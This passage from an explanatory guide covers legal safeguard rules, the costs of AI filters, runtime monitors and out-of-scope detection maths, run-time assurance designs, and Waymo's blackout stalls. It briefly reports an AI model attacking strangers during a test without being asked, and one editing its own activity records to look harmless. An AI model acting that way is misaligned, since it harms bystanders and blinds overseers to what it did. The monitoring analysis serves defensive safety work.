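Sometimes the law makes it an offence to remove a safeguard, even if nobody gets hurt. Machine guards are the classic example. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires employers to protect workers from hazards such as rotating parts and flying chips with one or more methods of guarding, such as barriers, two-handed controls and electronic safety devices. Britain's Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 are stricter about which method to use. They put fixed guards first wherever practicable, then other guards and protective devices, then aids such as push-sticks. They also require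 guards that people can't easily bypass or disable.

An employer can't escape these duties by showing that the machine runs well without its guard, or that the manufacturer agreed to remove it. Who pays for an injury is a separate question. Both sets of rules do, however, let an employer replace a guard with another that meets the legal standard, and the American rule allows more choice. This is a useful model for AI filters because it directs attention to whether people are still protected, rather than whether one component is still switched on.

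The US military's rules on autonomous weapons also apply regardless of what a supplier allows. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) replaced a 2012 version in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests, both during development and in operational conditions. The tests and other measures must provide enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also keep each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator.

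Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Exceptions include certain human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. This is very close to an operating envelope with a rule for leaving it. Whether removing one safeguard would require a new review depends on what the safeguard did.

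These requirements apply whatever the supplier's terms are. Even if a supplier accepted a demand for "all lawful uses", like the one the Pentagon made for Claude, the department would still have to test the weapon. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply a model for use in weapons. It also doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons, such as a model that only summarises intelligence reports.

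The policy may change. There is disagreement about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan argued for updating the department's definitions rather than rewriting them. Anyone relying on the 2023 text for an approval should first check whether a revision has replaced it.

### The case for fewer safeguards

Safeguards hinder legitimate users, especially those whose work resembles misuse. Suppose a filter on a public service stops 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate ones. If one request in 100 is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the filter blocks 950 harmful ones and 1,980 legitimate ones, or about two legitimate requests for each harmful one. That ratio may be acceptable if the harm is serious.

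The same filter could perform very differently for a team of security specialists. Suppose one in 10,000 of their requests is harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks 30 percent of the rest because they all concern hacking. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block nearly 30,000 legitimate ones to stop nine or ten harmful ones. The specialists might then fix fewer weaknesses in their own systems, or switch to a model with no protection at all. These figures are invented, but they show why one setting is unlikely to suit everyone.

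Evaluators have a different reason to ask for removal. If they test a dangerous ability with the filter on, a low score may reflect the filter rather than the model, and they would then underestimate what someone could do with the model if the filter failed. Testing without filters is one way to reduce the elicitation gap. A rule against ever removing a safeguard would make it harder to find out how much depends on it.

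An approver can often meet the need without removing the whole safeguard. A security team doesn't need unrestricted answers about biology. An evaluator may need the filter off only for a week, on a computer with no internet access. The simulated study by Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, removed the same filters as the July test but put nobody outside at risk. For users who complain about wrongly blocked requests, improving the filter may be enough. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology safeguards and says the change substantially reduced false alarms.

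### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names, with different safeguards and access rules. Claude Fable 5.2 is the version for general use. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards look for risky queries about cybersecurity and biology and pass many of them to less capable models. In most of Anthropic's applications, flagged cybersecurity queries go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries go to Opus 5. Businesses that build their own products on the model have to configure this rerouting themselves.

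Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that need more help in these areas. Security teams and life scientists can apply through separate verification programmes. Anthropic mainly controls what people may ask Fable, while for Mythos it relies more on controlling who may ask. This continues an earlier arrangement. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that those two models also shared a base, and that Mythos 5 dropped some restrictions for a small group of partners.

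The safeguards seem to hinder ordinary users only slightly in at least one area. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent. These scores don't measure how much the safeguards hinder a specialist whose job is to find security flaws, and Anthropic's published comparison gives only the Mythos score for its cybersecurity tests.

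It is reasonable to replace a filter with a check on customers if the check is about as effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that one customer in 1,000 would try to misuse the model and the filter stops 95 percent of them, so that one customer in 20,000 succeeds. If every would-be misuser would succeed without the filter, the check would have to reduce their share of customers to one in 20,000 to do as well.

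A developer can't easily confirm from experience that no more than one in 20,000 verified customers will misuse the system. After 500 customers with no known misuse, the rule of three supports an upper limit of only 0.6 percent, or about one in 170. Supporting a limit of one in 20,000 would take around 60,000 customers without misuse, even if the developer noticed every case. The developer therefore has to rely on the quality of its checks, what it knows about each organisation and monitoring after it grants access.

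Vetting also has a more basic limitation. It reduces deliberate misuse, but it does nothing about harmful actions that the customer never requested. In the AISI incident, the model attacked strangers even though AISI was a trusted partner with a legitimate purpose and would presumably pass any check of its intentions. Unrequested actions call for other controls, such as restricted network access and a monitor that can stop the system. AISI (2026) likewise wrote of its own work that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

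### Questions for the approver

An approver should have written answers to the following questions before anyone changes the system. If an answer is missing, the approver should treat the altered system as untested in that respect.

1. What exactly does the requester need to do, and would a better filter or a narrower exception be enough?
2. How often does this version of the model cause harm with the safeguard off, and who measured that?
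3. What else will change at the same time, including users, tools, internet access and the number of requests?
4. Did the safeguard protect against misuse by people, mistakes by the model, or both?
5. What will now protect against each of those, and has anyone tested it with the old safeguard off?
6. What is the worst plausible result, and could anyone reverse it?
7. Which laws and contracts apply to this use, and does any of them require the safeguard itself?
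8. Who will watch the system while it runs, and can they stop it before an action takes effect?
9. When does the permission end, and who will check that the safeguard is working again?

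## Detecting use outside the tested scope

Written limits help only if someone notices when use goes beyond them. For example, a patient of the hypothetical clinic might mention chest pain in a message about an appointment. A runtime monitor is a component meant to catch such cases by checking, during use, whether the system is still within its limits.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A monitor can check whether the stated operating conditions hold, whether an input resembles the training or test data, or whether the model is likely to be wrong. These checks often give different results, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input well or fail on an ordinary one even when the operating conditions hold.

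*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) brings all three checks into one framework. A conditions monitor compares measurements such as position and speed with the written operational design domain (ODD). An input monitor checks only the incoming data and rejects inputs that differ too much from the training data. An error monitor checks the model's output or internal values for signs of failure. Researchers usually describe many error monitors as out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, but an alarm from one could mean either that the input was unusual or that the model processed a normal input badly.

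The team tried simple versions of all three monitors on a program that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained the program on computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles fell within a set approach path. The input monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The error monitor compared the values the program computed just before its output with those the program had computed for correct detections in training.

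The results are percentages of all the test images:

| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Conditions only | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input only | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Error only | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors rejected almost half of the program's wrong results, but also nearly four in ten of its correct ones. The program was wrong on 17.7 percent of the images they accepted, only slightly below its error rate of 20.2 percent on all images. About 38 percent of the error monitor's rejections were real errors. The conditions monitor and the input monitor, at 22 and 21 percent, were hardly better than rejecting images at random.

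The input monitor was much more useful when the team deliberately damaged the images. With heavy random noise, the program failed on 81.6 percent of images. The input monitor caught all of these failures, while the error monitor caught only about one in 17. The input monitor was much less effective with a moderate frosted-glass blur, catching less than a sixth of failures when the program failed on 38.6 percent of images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but reject too many good results for a safety-critical system.

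### Checking the stated conditions

Conditions are easiest to monitor when the limits are numbers. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) set such limits for a self-parking car. They class rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour and put fog in the worst class when visibility drops below 60 metres. During use, their software combines such readings to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

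Vague limits are much harder to monitor. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum examined 500 images from each of two datasets released by comma.ai, which makes the driving assistant openpilot. About 46.4 percent of one sample and 42.4 percent of the other fell outside the conditions in which comma.ai says openpilot works, often because the images showed an intersection. These shares don't describe the full datasets, because half of each sample consisted of images for which versions of the software produced sharply different steering.

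The researchers had to agree on what counted as a "sharp curve" before they could label the images consistently. One image showed a hiking trail, yet it broke none of the stated limits. The researchers also had GPT-4V, a 2023 model, check the images. When it judged an image to be within the limits, it was right 73.9 percent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but they can't determine how sharp a curve is allowed to be if the developer never decided.

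The clinic can check most of its envelope with ordinary software that counts the messages in a conversation, confirms the model version, requires a reviewer's approval and stops at 300 drafts a day. Simple rules work less well for checking the task and the stakes, because those depend on what a message means.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Where no simple rule exists, a monitor can score how unfamiliar an input is. Suppose the clinic has a small classifier that sorts messages into appointments, prescriptions and test results. It gives each topic a number called a logit, which is higher for more likely topics. In message A, someone asks to move an appointment, and the logits are 6, 2 and 1. In message B, someone asks whether a dog can take its owner's tablets, and the logits are 3, −1 and −2. These figures are invented.

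The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability. It converts the logits into probabilities and takes the largest:

maximum softmax probability = e^(largest logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all topics

A low score suggests an unfamiliar input, but messages A and B both score 0.976 because the formula depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both. The classifier has to assign every message to one of its three topics, so a message that belongs to none of them can still score high.

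The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(logit) over all topics)

Message A has an energy of −6.02 and message B has −3.02. Higher energy means less familiar, so this score separates them.

Other scores use the classifier's internal representation of a message, which places each message at a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far that point is from the average training message on a topic, allowing for how much such messages normally vary:

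d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the new message's point, μ is the average for the topic, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The detector uses the smallest distance to any topic. Suppose there are two dimensions, the nearest average for both messages is (0, 0), and the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Message A lies at (2, 0), so d² = (2 ÷ 2)² = 1. Message B lies at (0, 2), so d² = (2 ÷ 0.5)² = 16. Both are 2 units from the average, but B has a larger d² because ordinary messages vary much less in its direction.

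Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new point to the kth-closest stored training example, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the training data. If k = 1 and the closest example to A is at (2.3, 0.4) and the closest to B is at (0.6, 1.2), the distances are √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 for A and √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 for B. However, the operator has to store the examples and search them for every message.

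It isn't obvious whether a distance of 1 should trigger an alarm. A conformal p-value answers that by comparing the score with the scores of n ordinary messages that the clinic has held back:

p = (1 + number of held-back messages that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the clinic holds back 99 messages. If 59 of them score at least as high as A, then A's p-value is 60 ÷ 100 = 0.6. If only one scores at least as high as B, then B's is 2 ÷ 100 = 0.02. A monitor that flags every message with a p-value of 0.05 or less will flag at most 5 percent of ordinary messages on average, as long as they come from the same mix as the held-back ones. The method works with any score, but it can't guarantee how many unfamiliar messages the monitor will catch.

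### False alarms and rare events

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the sepsis models. This is the probability that a random out-of-scope input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-scope one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An operator also has to choose an alarm threshold, so researchers often report the false alarm rate at 95 percent detection (FPR@95). *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar et al., 2026) defines it as the share of safe requests a detector flags when it catches 95 percent of harmful ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) uses the same name for the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. Readers should check which definition each paper uses before comparing their numbers.

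A detector that catches 95 percent of out-of-scope requests with 5 percent false alarms scores 5 percent on either definition, which sounds excellent. Suppose that an operator runs it on a million requests, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, are out of scope. It catches 9,500 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 990,000 ordinary requests, which is 49,500 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

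9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 49,500) = 16 percent

If only 0.1 percent of requests are out of scope, the detector catches 950 of them and raises 49,950 false alarms, so about 2 percent of its alarms are real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take someone roughly 850 hours.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 percent in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second. A second check can also raise the share of real alarms. If a slower detector re-examines the 59,000 alarms from the first case and keeps 90 percent of the real ones and 10 percent of the false ones, 8,550 real alarms and 4,950 false ones remain, so about 63 percent are real. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same kind of score.

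Even a detector with many false alarms makes the remaining traffic safer. In the first case, only 500 of the 941,000 requests it lets through are out of scope, or about 0.05 percent, down from 1 percent of all requests. This is more useful when an alarm has a minor consequence, such as sending the message to a nurse, than when every alarm shuts the service down.

### Which detectors lead on image tests

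Mahalanobis scores currently do best on images overall, but by a small margin. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight image classifiers, using a new and unusually hard set of 655 photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, but belonged to none of those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, that someone had labelled as an electric ray. A Mahalanobis score came first on six of the eight classifiers, and the two leads the paper reports over the next detector were 2.1 and 2.8 percentage points.

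Detection depends much more on how closely unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones than on the choice of detector. With one strong classifier, the best detector wrongly accepted 1.2 percent of images in a set of plant photographs, 16.9 percent in a set called NINCO and 65 percent in the new test. *BootOOD* (2025) also reports that scores in earlier tests stopped improving once unfamiliar images looked like the known classes.

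Models that connect images with text were better at detecting out-of-scope images when they received a list of things similar to the classes they were meant to recognize. A language model suggested 20 such things for each of the 1,000 classes, and the best error rate fell to about 51 percent. It fell to 6 percent when the researchers supplied the correct names of everything in the test images, so the models could distinguish most of the images once they had the right alternatives. Operators who can guess which out-of-scope requests they will receive should give the detector that information.

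But training a detector on examples of unfamiliar data can make it look much better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained detectors on some unfamiliar datasets and tested them on one they had left out. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, one simple detector had mostly learned to recognise the particular dataset it trained on. Its AUROC was 0.945 on new images from that dataset, but only 0.747 on the one left out. A score that used no unfamiliar examples reached 0.808.

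On ImageNet, the same kind of training did help a little, raising the AUROC on unseen datasets from 0.891 to 0.917, still below the 0.989 from the usual test. Tuning a single number on a standard validation set did no harm on either collection. Combining several scores can also help, according to *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Before buying a detector, an operator should ask how it performed on a kind of unfamiliar data that its makers hadn't used to build it.

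### Gradual drift

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes even though each input looks normal, so checking inputs one at a time would miss the change. Suppose that 20 percent of messages in the clinic's trial were about test results, compared with 25 percent of the 1,000 messages it received this week. If nothing had changed, the weekly share would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. A rise of 5 points is nearly four standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

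For a measurement such as message length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two whole distributions. It finds the largest gap between the share of old messages below some length and the share of new messages below it:

D = largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)| over all lengths x

With n trial messages and m new ones, a gap larger than about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m) would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. For 1,000 of each, the threshold is 6.1 percentage points. If half of the trial messages were under 40 words but only 42 percent of this week's are, the gap is at least 8 points, so the test detects a change.

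Slow changes can stay below the threshold every week. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + excess − allowance)

Suppose the clinic measures the excess in standard deviations, sets the allowance at 0.5 and raises an alarm when S goes above 4. If the share of messages about test results is one standard deviation too high every week, no single week looks unusual, but S grows by 0.5 a week and the alarm sounds in the ninth week.

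For free text, the clinic can train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and test it on messages left out of the training. If the test messages are split evenly between old and new and there has been no drift, the classifier should be right about half the time. On 1,000 such messages, accuracy above about 52.6 percent would be evidence of drift. Staff can also read the messages that the classifier most confidently labels as new, which can help them see what has changed.

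These tests can raise an alarm when nothing important has changed. If the clinic checks 20 unrelated measurements every week at the 5 percent level, it should expect about one false alarm a week. If a very large service compares a million old messages with a million new ones, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold is only 0.2 percentage points, so the test will detect changes too small to matter. The operator should therefore decide in advance how large a change would require new safety tests.

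### Requests to a language model

Distance scores also work on text, once software converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Ganguly and colleagues compare new requests with about 40,000 ordinary ones, using three embedding models and no harmful examples. When set to detect 95 percent of one collection of offensive posts, their detector had a false alarm rate of 2 percent, compared with 75.2 percent for the best existing alternative they tested.

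The improvement is large, but the safe and harmful texts came from different collections, so the detector may have partly responded to style or length rather than safety. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) shows how much length can matter. One detector that used a small language model's internal values had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared spam with ordinary messages of similar length. Another score rose from 0.828 to 0.848.

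Saghir also found a distance score that ranked hateful posts as more ordinary than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. The hateful posts were centred farther from the reference but packed so closely together that many had smaller distances than the harmless posts. A classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644 with the same measurements. Operators with even a small set of labelled examples should use them to check that higher scores correspond to the cases they want to detect.

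Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise off-topic requests. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) does this with artificial examples, each pairing a chatbot's instructions with a request that either fits them or doesn't. Artificial examples are easy to produce, but real requests are harder to classify. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built off-topic detectors for a cash-management chatbot at the bank JPMorgan Chase and tested them on 200 real queries, 46 of which were off-topic.

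Their best detector was right 76 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2, given a written prompt, was right 72 percent. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right 77 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also used macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on on-topic and off-topic queries. Their detector scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, while never flagging anything would score about 0.44. Their method scored much higher, 0.92, at detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

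General-purpose models can be good at detecting out-of-scope requests when they have a clear list of permitted topics. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of 150 kinds of request, and it detected 85.6 percent of the requests that fitted none of them. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that they had trained for the task, detected 58.1 percent. But RoBERTa sorted in-scope requests more accurately (96 percent against 89.2) and took about 2 milliseconds per request instead of nearly a second.

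The better choice depends on how rare out-of-scope requests are. In this test they made up 18 percent of requests. The published scores imply that Haiku wrongly flagged about 3.5 percent of in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 0.2 percent. If only 1 percent of requests were out of scope, about 20 percent of Haiku's alarms would be correct, compared with 70 percent of RoBERTa's. Haiku would still miss far fewer out-of-scope requests, so it suits an operator for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

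The language model that answers the requests can also abstain, meaning that it declines a request outside its assigned purpose. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, gave models 21 narrow jobs, such as scheduling medical appointments, and then asked them exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also reworded the questions to look relevant to the job. These are some of the English results, in percent:

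| Model | Relevant requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |

These models are all old now, and the best of them already did well, but they differed too much for an operator to assume that any capable model will stay within its job. Adding a reminder of the instructions after each request raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised requests from 4.2 to 85.4 percent and had little effect on relevant ones. The same reminder made Gemma-3 (27B) reject most relevant requests.

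One failure can also make later ones more likely. In one of the jobs, Llama refused 99.6 percent of plain off-topic questions, but only 53 percent after it had accepted a disguised request. A monitor that checks each message separately would miss this effect.

Some uses become visible only across many conversations, because each message might look normal on its own. An operator can have a language model summarise each conversation in a sentence, then group similar summaries by their embeddings and ask someone to compare the groups with the written envelope. The clinic might find that relatives often write on behalf of elderly patients, although it tested the system only with adults writing for themselves.

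Such analysis is possible at a very large scale. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in this general way, although it looked for known kinds of misconduct, not new uses. A smaller operator can start with a random sample. If a new use accounts for one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. The operator would need about 20,000 conversations to expect 20 examples, which might be enough to form a recognisable group.

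### Where detection fails

Training a model to estimate how likely each input is, then flagging the unlikely ones, can miss unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that generative models can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. Saghir's backward rankings show the same problem with language models' internal values.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that 100 tosses almost always produce one of them. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags only unlikely sequences would miss the change.

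Embeddings behave similarly. Ganguly and colleagues found that ordinary requests lie in a thin shell around their average, with almost none near the centre. A detector can therefore look for inputs unusually close to the average as well as those unusually far from it. This fixes the coin example, but it doesn't help when unfamiliar inputs lie at a normal distance from the average.

Fang and colleagues proved limits on what OOD detectors can learn in 2022. As Lee and Kang summarise the theory, there is no general guarantee that a rule fitted to one kind of unfamiliar data will work on another. Overlap is a further obstacle. If a share s of out-of-scope requests looks exactly like ordinary requests, a detector must flag those at the same rate as ordinary ones, so

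detection rate ≤ (1 − s) + s × false alarm rate

If half of the out-of-scope requests are indistinguishable from ordinary ones, a detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate can catch at most 52.5 percent of them all. More data or a better model won't raise that limit unless it gives the detector additional information.

The score s can be 1 even when a system is used for an untested purpose. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise doctors' letters and has tested it with doctors who read the summaries alongside the originals. An insurer then starts using the same summaries to refuse claims without reading the letters. An omission that a doctor would have noticed can now leave a patient without treatment, but no score based on the inputs can detect this change, because the letters and instructions are the same as before.

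The clinic would have the same problem if its assistant sent replies overnight with no nurse to correct them. Similarly, a request to test a hospital network's defences may read the same whether the person asking works for that hospital or for another one.

### What to record besides inputs

An operator therefore needs records of how people use the system, as well as what they type into it:

| Record | Problem it could reveal |
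|---|---|
| Purpose of the use, and who relies on the output | An insurer using summaries that only doctors had tested |
| Model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguard settings | A configuration that nobody tested |
| Each tool call and its effect | An assistant changing records that it should only read |
| Reviewers' edits, approvals and time per draft | Approval without real checking |
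| Number of requests, by user and hour | More work than reviewers handled in the trial |
| Complaints, corrections and harm | A higher failure rate than in the tests |
| Alarms, and what people found when they checked | A detector that no longer works well |

Some of these records matter only in combination. Suppose the clinic's nurses spent about 90 seconds on each draft during the trial and edited 30 percent of the drafts. Six months later they spend eight seconds and edit 2 percent. The messages haven't changed, and a nurse still approves every reply, so neither an input monitor nor a simple approval check would raise an alarm. But the assistant is now close to sending replies without review, which the clinic never tested.

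The drafts may have improved. To find out, the clinic could insert known errors into a few practice drafts and count how many the nurses catch. It also needs to check a random sample of messages that set off no alarm, because the alarms don't show what the detector missed.

The system shouldn't be able to change its own records. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. People can also misstate their purpose, so the operator should sometimes compare the stated purpose with how the output was used. For the hospital's summaries, that means asking the insurer how it reaches its decisions, because the hospital's own logs wouldn't show this.

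## Falling back at the limit, and extending the limit with new tests

A monitor that detects a problem is useful only if the system then has something safer to do, which engineers call the fallback. For a train, the fallback can usually be to stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a language model that stops halfway through a task may leave things worse than if it had never started.

### Run-time assurance

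The best-known design for an automatic fallback is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts: an untrusted controller that does the normal work, a monitor, and a much simpler, thoroughly checked controller as the fallback. The untrusted controller can be an AI model that nobody fully understands. Engineers now use the broader term run-time assurance for such designs.

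Suppose an AI model flies a delivery drone that must not leave a fenced-off block of airspace. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The AI model proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out the worst position and speed the drone could reach before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still stop the drone inside the fence from there, the command goes through.
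4. If not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
5. The AI model gets control back only when the drone is well inside the fence, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

The takeover has to happen before the drone reaches the fence. The distance it needs is

distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a) + e

Here v is the drone's speed, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the braking rate and e is the possible error in the measured position. Using invented figures, if v is 20 metres per second, t is 1 second, a is 4 metres per second squared and e is 5 metres, the distance is 20 + 50 + 5 = 75 metres. At 30 metres per second, it is 147.5 metres.

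The simple controller has an operating envelope too. If a tailwind and a heavy parcel cut the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 20 metres per second needs about 92 metres to stop, so a takeover 75 metres from the fence comes too late. Within the controller's envelope, the claim that the drone stays inside the fence no longer depends on the AI model. This protection covers only the fence, so the drone could still hit a kite.

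### What a guard can know

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for building AI systems this way in general. They say that testing alone can't support claims of very rare failure, so engineers also need to understand how a critical component works, and nobody understands trained models well enough. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are components that check its behaviour and step in when necessary. Ideally, the guards should contain no AI, so engineers can verify them by established methods. A drone's fence meets this standard because ordinary navigation equipment can both check and enforce it.

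A self-driving car is harder to guard. Conventional software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it has to know where everything is, and it usually gets that information from an AI model that interprets data from the cameras and other sensors. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that such a guard "will depend on the model", meaning the car's internal picture of its surroundings. If that picture leaves out a cyclist, the guard will approve a path that hits the cyclist.

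The guard could have its own, simpler sensing. Radar-based automatic emergency braking is one example, and engineers can verify it for narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it doesn't prevent other kinds of crash, and a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a gentler layer between the main system and the emergency brakes. If the main system detects a cardboard box and would drive over it, the middle layer might classify the box as an unknown object and change lanes before the emergency brakes come on. Because this layer uses AI, the safety argument can't rely on it, but it makes harsh braking rarer. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the system's task. For example, a shuttle bus on its own isolated track doesn't need sophisticated AI to detect pedestrians.

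The argument is persuasive where a simple sensor can measure the danger. No such sensor exists for bad medical advice, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards for general-purpose language models are weak, partly because nobody knows in advance where people will use them. An operator with one narrow use can build a better guard. For example, the invented clinic could have ordinary software compare every dose in a draft with the patient's medication list. That guard also depends on accurate information about the world, and it can pass a wrong dose if the list is out of date.

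### Stopping safely on the road

In automated driving, the usual fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE's J3016 defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 on SAE's scale of automation, the system can prompt a person in the driver's seat to take over. At level 4, the vehicle has to reach the minimal risk condition without help.

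A stopped car isn't necessarily safe, since it may be in the middle of a junction rather than on a hard shoulder. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. He writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help where a human driver wouldn't pause.

A draft UN regulation may leave this gap open. It uses the term "mitigated risk condition", and SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft's reporting rules, notes that makers wouldn't have to report a car that reached this condition but stopped in an unsafe place.

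### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment.

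Waymo (2026) later gave the state regulator a timeline. The first lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself.

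*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension didn't clear cars that were already stuck. The city admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

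At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). That ratio can work well on a normal day. As an invented example, suppose 20 assistants serve 1,000 cars, and each car needs help 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten cars need help at once, and there are too few assistants less than 0.2 percent of the time. Then a blackout leaves 300 cars needing help at once. If each request takes 30 seconds, the assistants clear 40 a minute, and the last car waits seven and a half minutes even if no new requests arrive.

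Even with twice the staff, the last car would wait nearly four minutes. Any fallback that relies on people therefore needs a test in which many units reach the limit at the same time for the same reason. The test should also include two complications that Smith raises. Stalled cars may block each other, so the order in which assistants free them matters, and a power cut could also take down the wireless network that carries the requests.

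Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights, as a Waymo director explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check, so it needs its own evidence of safety. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. If they were independent, they would support an upper limit of about one incident in 2,300 crossings, but they all happened in one city on one day, and remote assistants had confirmed some of them.

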